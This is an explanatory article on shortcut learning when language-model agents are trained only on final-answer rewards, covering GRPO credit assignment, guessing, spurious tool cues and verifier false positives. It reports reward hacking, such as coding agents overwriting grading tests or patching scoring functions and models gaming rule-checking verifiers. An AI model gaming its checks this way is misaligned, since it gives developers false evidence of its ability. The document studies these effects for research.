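# Shortcut learning when agents are rewarded only for correct final answers

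## Final-answer rewards and what counts as a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now train many agents this way. An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, by writing out reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine, or both. The score often depends only on the final answer, so an agent can learn to earn it without the reasoning or evidence the task's designers had in mind. It may guess among the likely answers, call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt, or produce a wrong answer that happens to pass the check. Researchers call such habits shortcuts. They are hard to notice during training because the score still looks good, and they tend to fail when conditions change.

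### One round of training

Suppose an agent is asked for the remainder when the sum of the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 83 is divided by 20. The agent can derive the answer using the standard formula for a sum of squares, which gives 194,054, or 9,702 twenties with 14 left over, and could confirm it with a few lines of code. It can also guess at random from the 20 possible answers, 0 to 19, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

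A training round starts when this question goes into the prompt. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over what to do next. It writes its attempt piece by piece, and the reasoning it writes before the answer is its *chain of thought*. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the policy continues from there. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's actions into plain text, which doesn't change the outside world, and tool actions, which fetch new information or alter the environment. Eventually the policy commits to an answer. The whole attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer, is called a *trajectory*.

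A *verifier* then checks only the answer. For the remainder question, it can be a one-line program that returns 1 if the answer is 14 and 0 otherwise. This number is the *final-answer reward*, also called an outcome or terminal reward. When answers are harder to match, developers sometimes use another language model as the verifier.

Finally, the training procedure updates the policy so that the steps of well-scored trajectories become more probable and the steps of badly scored ones less probable. To judge whether a trajectory scored well, a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy attempt the same question several times. An attempt's *advantage* is how much better it scored than the average attempt at that question, and it sets the sign and size of the update. The procedure has no information about which steps earned the reward. Working that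 out is the problem of *credit assignment*, which is hard when the only signal is a single number at the end of a long trajectory.

If one attempt works through the formula to get 14 and another gives 14 with no working, both receive a reward of 1 and, within the same group, the same advantage. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, says that careful analysis "earns exactly what a lucky guess earns".

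### Why developers check only the answer

The main alternative to final-answer rewards is training on demonstrations, which requires someone to supply good solutions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book organised around failed training runs, gives two reasons why adding demonstrations stops helping. No set of examples covers every situation in which an agent must decide, say, whether to search again, and a model that imitates its demonstrator perfectly is still no better than the demonstrator. Checking an answer, by comparing a number with the correct one or running a program patch against its tests, is often far easier than demonstrating how to reach it. This saves labelling but not computing, because each reward requires a complete attempt. Verma reports that, at scale, generating those attempts uses most of the compute.

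*Tulu 3* (2024), a project on open language models, gave this family of methods its name, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It used the existing recipe for training on human preferences but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) took the idea further. It started from a base model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, and rewarded correct final answers without constraining the content of the reasoning. A second reward of equal weight covered only format, for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. The policy made 16 attempts at each question. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its attempts grew longer as it came to check and revise its own work.

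DeepSeek's researchers also say they avoided using neural networks to grade answers or steps because they had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training, and retraining the graders takes substantial computing power. They checked only final answers partly to prevent this kind of exploitation, which critics now raise as a problem with answer-only checking itself.

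*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, April 2026) describes RLVR on chains of thought as a standard part of training recipes. Researchers applied it early to tool-using agents. *Search-R1* (2025) describes models that alternate between reasoning and search-engine queries and learn from a simple outcome reward. Two of them improved on baselines that answer from retrieved documents by an average of 41% and 20% in relative terms. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) stresses that such training scales easily because nobody has to supervise the intermediate steps. According to *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), most RLVR methods for tool use still relied on the outcome alone.

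A *process reward*, by contrast, scores individual steps of the trajectory. The scores come from people, a trained model or a *judge*, which is a language model prompted to grade. A process reward can distinguish a derivation from a guess, but it requires either step labels or a grader, which makes errors of its own.

### What makes a habit a shortcut

The concept is older than RLVR. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging test conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that had learned to detect grass, so it recognised cows in pastures but missed them on beaches.

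They illustrated the definition with a toy experiment, training a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All of them also work on fresh pictures of the same sort, so you can't tell from such a test which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training pictures but fails on fresh ones of the same sort. A shortcut works on those fresh pictures and fails only when the conditions shift, while the intended solution works in both cases.

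For an agent, the reward takes the place of the label, so a shortcut is a way of earning the reward that does not use the reasoning or evidence the designers meant the task to require, and that fails when conditions change. This definition is weak because it depends on what the designers meant. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and people do disagree about what the intended solution is for agents.

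### Guesses, cues and false positives

The guessed 14 is the simplest case, an *unsupported correct answer*, which is right although the steps before it do not establish it. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) write an agent's success rate as r + (1 − r)g, where r is the probability that it reasons its way to the answer and g is the probability that it gets there some other way when it does not. For blind guesses among 20 answers, g is 1/20. If the agent derives the remainder in 100 of 1,000 attempts and guesses in the rest, about 45 of the 900 guesses will be correct, so guesses receive 45 of the 145 rewards, or close to a third. Real training data contains similarly guessable answers. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the answers in a widely used training set of about 7,500 mathematics problems were whole numbers from −10 to 10, a range in which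 a blind guess succeeds 4.76% of the time.

A model can guess even when it has a tool that would supply the missing evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B small tables in which one decisive entry was missing, told it that missing meant unknown, and offered a single lookup that would resolve the question. In one set of 64 such cases, the model gave a definite answer without the missing evidence 21 times. Eleven of those answers happened to be right, and a final-answer reward would have credited all of them. By contrast, another open model, Gemma 4 31B, made the lookup in all 512 of its attempts in a related experiment.

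People can disagree about whether a method supports its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer in which guessing, enumeration or the like replaces the step the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues accept methods that differ from the reference solution if experts would regard them as legitimate. One of their problems asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a certain 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until a product matched. They count this as a hack because it skips the number theory they take the problem to target. But the match proves the answer, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Whether bypassing the expected method counts as a shortcut here depends on what the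 problem-setter wanted.

Ren and colleagues tested eleven models on competition and frontier-level science problems and measured what share of their credited answers were hacks. GPT-4.1, the weakest model, had the highest share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because their panel of judges missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed, which makes the 8.2% figure less reliable than the 44.1% figure. Because the study tested finished models, it can't establish whether final-answer training caused the hacking.

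Other shortcuts occur in the middle of the trajectory. A *spurious cue* is a feature of the prompt that is correlated with an action or answer in training but is irrelevant to the task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a tag, in one version the word "REFERENCE", before factual questions, for which a web search helps, but not before mathematics questions. After training on both, agents ran many more web searches on mathematics problems when the tag was present. If the tag came before the remainder question, an agent with this habit might search the web, ignore the results, work through the formula and answer 14. The answer and derivation would be correct, but the search would be unnecessary, and the verifier never checks it.

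In a *false positive*, the verifier accepts a wrong answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for the rule behind the directions, such as "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car." Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that only tests whether the output sorts those particular trains correctly will accept the list, although it contains no rule and can't classify a new train. A stricter verifier could reject the list, but even a perfect answer check would accept the guessed 14 and the needless search, because the final answer is correct in both cases.

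### Waste, mistakes and reward hacking

An agent that runs three searches when one would do is wasteful, but waste alone is not a shortcut. Yang and colleagues distinguish merely wasteful agents, which search too much whether or not the tag is present, from cue-driven agents, which search because of the tag. They pose the same question with and without the tag and compare how often the agent calls the tool. Efficiency can even be a misleading sign that an agent is not taking a shortcut, since guessing without searching is about the most efficient trajectory possible.

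Training mostly corrects ordinary mistakes. An agent that slips in the multiplication and answers 13 gets a reward of 0, and if other attempts in the group succeeded, the update makes its trajectory less likely. Errors that happen not to change the final answer are harder cases. Suppose the agent arrives at a total of 194,074, which is 20 too many. The remainder is still 14, so the agent is rewarded even though its steps do not establish the answer. This is an unsupported correct answer but hardly a shortcut, because the same slip would not reliably earn the reward on the next question. A shortcut is a tendency of a policy, and one trajectory is weak evidence of a tendency. In a larger experiment by Bronder, Qwen3-32B made an unsupported claim on 31 prompts, but on 29 of them it did so in only one of two tries.

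*Reward hacking* is the broader term for behaviour that collects reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. Coding agents have overwritten the tests meant to grade them and patched the scoring function. Helff and colleagues distinguish their train example from such cases because a model that lists trains exploits what the verifier fails to test, without tampering with the verifier itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the usual sign as verifier reward rising while performance on the intended task falls. Verma saw something close to this in a run where the training score held at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

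False positives can make reward and accuracy diverge. Guesses and cue-driven searches can both end in correct answers, so accuracy may rise with the reward, and a developer who watches only for divergence can miss them. Yu and colleagues found tasks on which RLVR raised accuracy even though truncating the model's written reasoning barely changed its answer.

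## How one reward at the end changes every step

A short calculus derivation shows how an update affects a guess, a needless search or a harmless mistake. It also shows when training should remove these habits.

### The policy gradient

A policy writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy writes token a after the text s. The probability of a whole attempt y is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Tool results come from outside, so their probabilities don't depend on θ. If R(y) is the attempt's final-answer reward, 1 or 0, training tries to raise the expected reward:

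J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible attempts y.

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. This gives the *policy gradient*:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) × ( ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T | s_T) ) ].

Each term in the inner bracket is the direction to move the parameters to make one token more likely. The single number R(y) multiplies every term, so the token that settled the answer gets the same multiplier as a token that contributed nothing.

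With this basic formula, failed attempts contribute nothing because their reward is 0. Practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an average. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged, since the ∇log π terms average to zero over the policy's own attempts. But it makes the estimate less noisy, and each failed attempt now lowers the probability of its own tokens.

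In GRPO, the baseline is the group's mean reward, and the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

When a fraction q of a group of attempts is correct, the group-normalized advantage is √((1 − q)/q) for each correct attempt and −√(q/(1 − q)) for each incorrect one. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out that every token in an attempt gets the same value.

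Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the remainder question. Two derive 14 correctly, two guess 14, and four give wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the four rewarded attempts have an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the other four have −1. Every token in both derivations gets +1, and so does every token in both guesses. (If all eight had succeeded, or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the policy nothing.)

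The guesses can even be reinforced more strongly than the derivations. The original form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token of a ten-token guess gets 50 times the weight of a token in a 500-token derivation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops both the length normalisation and the division by the standard deviation. This removes the bonus for brevity, but a token in a guess still gets as much weight as a token in a derivation.

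### Can finer credit assignment help?

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage partly for convenience. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in an attempt, so a token that lowers the prediction can get a negative advantage even if the attempt succeeds. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this second network is hard to train when only the last token carries a reward, and that GRPO performs comparably without it. GRPO compares attempts instead, and developers often run it with far more attempts per prompt for this reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

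GRPO can also use process rewards. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow it, so early and late tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages. With a single reward at the end, every token in the attempt has the same future reward and therefore the same advantage.

A forecaster that always gave the exact probability of the verifier accepting the final answer would fix some of this, but it would still give credit for guessing. Before a blind guess at the remainder, the forecast would be 1/20. Once the agent had written "14", it would be 1, and the guess would get credit for the whole rise. A web search that makes no difference to the answer would leave the forecast unchanged and get no credit, which is an improvement on GRPO. The arithmetic slip that makes the total exactly 20 too large would also get neither credit nor blame. Better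 credit assignment can identify the steps that earned the reward, even when one of them is a guess.

### Does training amplify mistakes?

The policy gradient seems to imply something worse, that training makes an agent's errors more and more common. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRAG-R1*, which describes a training method for agents that search and manage their own memory, present this as a theorem. They take a trajectory of T steps that includes an erroneous step, one whose true contribution to success is negative. With only an outcome reward r, they argue, each step gets an implicit reward of r/T. A small update in that direction multiplies the probability of the erroneous step by about

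1 + μ × (r/T) × ‖∇log π‖²,

where μ is the learning rate, the size of each update. Nothing in the added term can be negative when r is positive, so the step becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that over many rounds the errors grow steadily unless the agent has some way to remove them from its context.

The argument works for one rewarded trajectory if we consider only the erroneous step's own term in the update. It doesn't support the conclusion about many rounds, because the same step also appears in attempts that fail. Jiang and colleagues omit GRPO's group baseline for simplicity and follow only the rewarded trajectories.

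Suppose that at a certain point in a problem, the policy works carefully in 700 of 1,000 attempts and carelessly in the other 300. Careful attempts succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 30%, so the overall success rate is 65%. Ninety careless attempts earn a reward, and each has an advantage of 1 − 0.65 = +0.35 before any division by the standard deviation. The other 210 fail, with an advantage of −0.65 each. The advantages of the careless attempts sum to 90 × 0.35 − 210 × 0.65 = −105, so on average the update makes carelessness less common.

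There is a general rule behind this. In the simplest model, where each option has its own adjustable score, the expected push on an option is

(probability of choosing it) × (success rate after choosing it − average success rate).

A step that lowers the chance of success has a negative second factor. The theorem still fails without a baseline, because a baseline doesn't change the expected update.

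A narrower problem remains. A single update may reinforce a bad step that happened to appear in an attempt that succeeded by luck, and this will happen often when there are few attempts per question. The greater concern is that a step can be unsound without lowering the success rate. On average, updates don't discourage the needless search, for example, and they reinforce a guess that succeeds more often than the alternative.

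### Competing strategies

The same rule can describe whole strategies. Suppose the policy uses a sound method with probability p and a shortcut with probability 1 − p, and that the verifier accepts their answers at rates s and c. The average success rate is ps + (1 − p)c. Subtracting it gives the sound method an advantage of (1 − p)(s − c) and the shortcut an advantage of −p(s − c). Multiplying each by its probability gives equal and opposite pushes:

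sound method: p(1 − p)(s − c), shortcut: −p(1 − p)(s − c).

The direction depends only on whether s is larger than c, not on why a strategy succeeds. On the remainder question, a derivation that works 60% of the time beats a guess that works 5% of the time. On a yes-or-no question where long derivations often run out of space and only 45% reach the right answer, a coin flip does better because it is right 50% of the time.

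Jiang and colleagues describe a similar pressure in search tasks. Most of the questions need only one retrieval or a little reasoning, so short trajectories often receive more reward than long ones, and training tends to overfit to the short ones. This explains stereotyped search behaviour better than their theorem does, because the explanation depends on how often short trajectories succeed.

In a 2026 post on toy models of reinforcement learning, the alignment research group Geodesic simulated a policy choosing between a faithful strategy that succeeds 80% of the time, a hack that always succeeds, and a third option that earns less than either. When the faithful strategy and the hack start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful strategy first, because the push on each option is proportional to its probability. But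 training still favours the hack, and with enough updates the policy switches to it. A developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same run depending on when training stops.

If the two strategies succeed equally often, the formula above gives no push either way between them. Yet a third option, failure, is usually in play as well, and then a tie doesn't stay a tie. For two answers that always earn the reward, with probabilities π₁ and π₂ and an overall success rate J, the simple model gives

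rate of change of log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J).

Whichever answer starts out more probable increases its lead, and the effect fades only as failures disappear. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in an analysis of GRPO-style training. As long as the verifier is more likely to accept good answers than bad ones, training eliminates the bad answers and converges to the good one that was most probable at the start.

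Chance can also affect which option wins. Geodesic ran a simulation in which two equally good options started out equally likely. With small groups and large updates, different runs ended up with different winners, depending on what the policy happened to sample in the first few rounds. Larger groups and smaller updates made this less common. In another simulation, two kinds of internal reasoning did equally well on the training task, but one of them failed when conditions changed. The success curves during training were the same whichever kind dominated at the start, but only the run that began with more of the reliable kind still did well under the changed conditions.

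These models have three options, and Geodesic says explicitly that they prove nothing about language models. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) offers some evidence from an artificial setup. The experimenters built a language model that mixed two policies, "Alice" and "Bob", and gave it the same underlying questions in two versions. When they rewarded correct answers only on Bob's version, accuracy on that version rose, the probability of answering as Bob approached 1, and accuracy on Alice's version fell to 0%. Rewarding only Alice's version had the reverse effect. The experimenters interpret the drop in accuracy as a change in which policy the model uses, not a loss of ability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

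### Training as a filter

There is a different way to ask what training does, which is to skip the individual updates and work out where they ought to end up. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own attempts, where π₀ is the starting model. The policy then has to maximise

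expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every rejected answer gets a factor of 1. The odds between two accepted answers are therefore exactly what they were in the starting model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this behaviour a filter, because it changes how much probability the accepted answers get in total without changing the mix among them.

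For example, a starting model might reach an accepted answer by sound reasoning 30% of the time, reach one by a shortcut 10% of the time, and give a rejected answer the other 60%. As the penalty weakens, the optimum changes as follows.

| Penalty β | Sound | Shortcut | Rejected | Shortcut's share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
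| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| Close to 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

One in four accepted answers uses the shortcut throughout training, so a researcher who inspects only those answers may report that training made no difference. But users see all the answers, and among these the shortcut becomes two and a half times as common as before.

Pooling different questions can raise the overall share of accepted answers that use shortcuts, even if the share for each question stays the same. Suppose the starting model's answers are accepted 80% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, and shortcuts produce 5% of the accepted answers on the easy question and half on the hard one. Across both questions, shortcuts account for 10% of accepted answers. If perfect filtering brings both acceptance rates to 100% without changing the shortcut share for either question, the pooled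 share rises to 27.5%, because the hard question now supplies half of the accepted answers. Li and colleagues calculated that pure filtering would raise the pooled share by 0.057 in their experiment, so they calculated the share for each question and averaged those instead.

### Fitting the two results together

When strategies compete, the one with the higher success rate becomes more likely, but the filter doesn't change the odds between accepted answers. These results are consistent because the comparison between strategies includes their failures, while the filter result covers only complete attempts that got the same reward.

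Suppose the starting model tries the sound method in 90% of its attempts and succeeds in a third of them, which gives the 30% in the table. It uses the shortcut in the other 10%, and the shortcut always works. After complete filtering, the shortcut rises from 10% to 25% of all attempts, because filtering removes only failed attempts and the shortcut never fails. Its share of the accepted answers stays at 25%.

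How much training can favour the shortcut depends on whether the policy can learn to stop failing with the sound method. If the failures are slips it can learn to avoid, filtering removes them, both strategies then succeed every time, and the shortcut no longer has an advantage. If they come from an unreliable tool or a limit on the model's ability, as with the faithful strategy in Geodesic's simulation, the gap in success rates remains. The optimum then depends on each strategy's average reward, and the odds in favour of the shortcut grow by a factor of e^((c − s)/β). If the sound method succeeds 80% of the time (s = 0.8), the shortcut always succeeds (c = 1), and the penalty is β = 0.05, that factor is e⁴, or about 55.

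Policy-gradient training doesn't follow the filter exactly even in the simplest case. In the example with 30%, 10% and 60%, suppose each of the three is a single answer with its own adjustable score, and there is no penalty. The log-odds of the sound answer over the shortcut begin to rise at a rate of (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.12, whereas the filter would keep them fixed. The sound answer benefits only because it started out more likely than the shortcut. If their starting percentages were swapped, the shortcut would benefit by the same amount.

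### When questions share parameters

A real model also uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this in an environment small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Their 64 prompts were the multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99". The model was a small transformer with 101,706 parameters.

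The verifier was designed to accept the correct product and one particular wrong string for each prompt. At one extreme, every prompt had its own wrong string, and at the other, all 64 prompts shared the same one. The verifier could make the same number of mistakes in both cases. Li and colleagues first trained the model on a mixture of correct, random and accepted wrong answers, which gave it a starting accuracy of 44.1%. Accepted wrong answers made up about 12.8% of its rewarded answers. If training only filtered out unrewarded answers, that share would stay the same.

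After reinforcement learning, the share was 2.5% and true accuracy was 97.4% when each prompt had its own wrong string. When all the prompts had the same wrong string, the share was 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%.

Suppose the verifier accepts "07" for 6 × 8 but for none of the other 63 problems. Writing "07" earns a reward on 6 × 8 and fails on the rest, and the baseline makes each failure lower the probability of writing "07" for that problem. Because the same parameters help produce "07" for every problem, those failures also make it less likely for 6 × 8. If the verifier accepts "07" for all 64 problems, there are no failures to lower its probability.

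Let V be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. An accepted "07" has an advantage of 1 − V, and a rejected one has −V. Let u be the fraction of the model's "07" answers that falls on prompts that accept it, weighted by how strongly an update on each prompt affects the prompt in question. The combined push is then proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

So the shared parameters make a wrong answer more likely when u is greater than the current pass rate, and less likely when u is smaller. Since the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can spread early on and then decline. This rule is a guide to the direction of only one part of the effect, and Li and colleagues found that the omitted parts were about as large. The rule agreed with the direction of the full cross-prompt effect in 93% of comparisons averaged over prompts and 70% of those for individual prompts.

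A control experiment strongly suggests that sharing one transformer across prompts is responsible. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, with the same starting parameters, and trained each copy only on its own prompt. The number of prompts with the same wrong string then made almost no difference. Even when the same wrong string was accepted for all 64 prompts, the copies reduced its share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

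The main figure of 0.160 is much less reliable. It averages ten runs whose final shares ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median, 0.11, was below the starting value. The average also changes considerably with the learning rate. Li and colleagues chose the smallest rate that brought the verifier's reward to within 0.001 of the best, as a developer without access to the true answers might do.

| Learning rate | Change in share, separate wrong strings | Change in share, one common wrong string |
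|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

In every row the common string does better than the separate ones, and the same was true with other training algorithms wherever training converged. Whether a given wrong answer ends above or below its starting share can depend on the learning rate. With a common string, the average verifier reward rounded to 1.000 at rates of both 0.001 and 0.003, so a developer could not have told from the reward that one of them had left the model giving many wrong answers. Li and colleagues also trained with GRPO in groups of eight attempts, and at the learning rate their rule selected, the common string's share rose by 0.663.

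A stronger KL penalty brings training closer to the filter, but this can lower accuracy. With separate wrong strings, raising β to 0.3 kept the share at its starting value and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty prevented training from removing the errors.

These accepted answers were wrong, but the same calculation applies to correct answers that the agent guessed, because the update depends only on the reward. Gupta and Joshi similarly count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, however, because the correct products had little in common from one prompt to the next and so gained little from sharing, while the common wrong string gained a lot. A sound method, such as the formula for a sum of squares, works on many questions, so it should also gain from sharing.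 The experiment can't show whether shortcuts or sound methods would prevail in a large language model, where a shortcut is usually a way of approaching a problem rather than a fixed string.

### Two patches of equal size

The experiment has a practical consequence for repairing a verifier. Li and colleagues trained a model that started out prone to both kinds of error, the string common to all the prompts and a separate string for each. They compared two patches. One made the verifier reject the common string on all 64 prompts, and the other made it reject the 64 separate strings. Each patch removed 64 mistakes, so the two would look equally good in an audit that counts the verifier's errors.

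At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the common string and 90.9% after removing the separate strings. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 55), and the common-string patch gave higher accuracy in nine of ten runs. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 under both patches. A comparison policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of 6 points, so Li and colleagues attribute the other 32 points to parameter sharing, assuming that the two effects are additive.

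Gupta and Joshi, reviewing the wider literature, reach a compatible view that the structure of a verifier's errors seems to matter more than their rate. In one set of controlled tasks they review, the damage from an exploitable error tracked the product of how often the policy initially produced it and the advantage it brought. Earlier studies of training with imperfect verifiers disagree about whether it amplifies a model's existing errors or only preserves them. Li and colleagues suggest the studies may disagree because they differed in how widely the accepted errors were shared across tasks, since some involved flaws specific to one task and others involved a trick that worked on every task. They haven't measured this in the language models concerned. They recommend that audits check whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already produces across many prompts.

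## What goes wrong when correct answers are rare

On average, an update favours whichever strategy succeeds more often, but training estimates each update from a small group of attempts at each question. When correct answers are rare, most groups contain none, so the policy learns slowly, and much of what it does learn comes from attempts that succeeded by luck.

### Groups that teach nothing

In GRPO, a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed teaches the policy nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts carries no signal is

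p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The first term is the chance that they all succeed, and the second is the chance that they all fail. For groups of eight, about 66% carry no signal at a 5% pass rate, and 92% at a 1% pass rate. Groups of 16 reduce those figures to 44% and 85%, but take twice as much compute. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that handles questions differently according to their difficulty, uses the same calculation to identify a productive middle range of pass rates, from 20% to 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal.

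The pass rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent must get n steps right and each has a 0.9 probability of success, it succeeds with probability 0.9^n, which is 35% for 10 steps, 12% for 20 and 1.5% for 40. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. Guessing the final answer skips those steps, so its success rate doesn't fall as the task gets longer. In this example, from 29 steps on, working through the steps succeeds less often than a blind guess among 20 answers, and the average update starts to favour guessing.

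*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between the share of questions with no correct attempt and performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). A weaker model fails more questions anyway, so we can't tell from this correlation how much harm the lack of a training signal on those questions does.

### Lucky guesses among the rewards

Suppose the agent derives the answer to the remainder question in only 1 of 100 attempts and guesses among the 20 options in the other 99. About five of the guesses will be right, so guesses will make up about 83% of the rewarded attempts. This share depends on how often the agent can derive the answer and how many options there are. In this table, derivations always succeed and every other attempt is a blind guess.

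| Attempts that derive the answer | Guesses' share of rewards, 4 options | 20 options | 200 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 33% |

In real training, the rewarded attempts also include some with partly sound reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model as a judge and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the attempts that reached the correct answer, across various models before reinforcement learning. During training, accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed at about 30%, roughly as the filter model would predict. *FAPO* suggests that such attempts can help at first, as stepping stones to a full solution, but hinder learning later.

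Even when guesses collect 83% of the rewards, the average update doesn't favour guessing as a strategy. Per 100 attempts, the one derivation has an advantage of +0.94 before normalisation, and the advantages of the 99 guesses sum to −0.94 because most of them fail. But the policy learns from groups of eight attempts, and only about 39% of those groups contain both right and wrong answers. In four out of five of these mixed groups, no attempt derives the answer, so the update can only favour correct guesses over wrong ones, which raises the probability of "14" relative to the other 19 answers.

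If the question comes up often enough in training, the agent may learn to write 14 by rote. On this question, writing 14 always earns the reward, and it starts out about five times as common as the derivation. When two answers always succeed, training favors the more common one, so this lead grows. Other questions have other answers, so training on them may weaken the habit through shared parameters, but only to the extent that the model treats the questions alike.

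GRPO's normalisation also gives rare successes extra weight. Wang and colleagues calculate that the only correct attempt in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whereas each correct attempt in an evenly divided group gets 1. On a four-option question, blind guessing should produce about four correct attempts in 16, so a group with only one has done worse than chance, but that attempt still gets the larger advantage. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division by the standard deviation because the advantage of a correct attempt grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero.

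Researchers disagree about how to treat rare successes. Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct attempt the same weight, however rare it is. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead amplifies rare correct answers further because they are hard to obtain. SignBalance makes more sense for answers that are easy to guess, and amplification for those an agent is unlikely to reach by chance.

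The evidence for SignBalance is suggestive. On a model with half a billion parameters, it averaged 43.1% across four benchmarks with small answer sets, compared with 38.5% for GRPO, and the two scored almost the same on four open-ended benchmarks. However, *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that keeps GRPO's normalisation but changes other parts, averaged 42.8% on the same small-answer benchmarks. Guessing can also raise scores on these benchmarks, so higher accuracy can't establish that the model guessed less.

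### Good steps in failed attempts

The opposite error is punishing good work because something else went wrong. Suppose two of eight attempts at a research question find the right document but misread a figure in it. A third guesses correctly without searching, and the other five fail in other ways. The guess gets an advantage of about +2.6. Each failed attempt gets about −0.38, and in the two attempts that found the document, this penalty applies to every token of the good searches.

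Over many groups, training will still reinforce a search that really helps, but this may take a long time when success is rare. The penalty for each failed attempt is larger on easy questions than on hard ones; a single failure among eight attempts gets −2.6.

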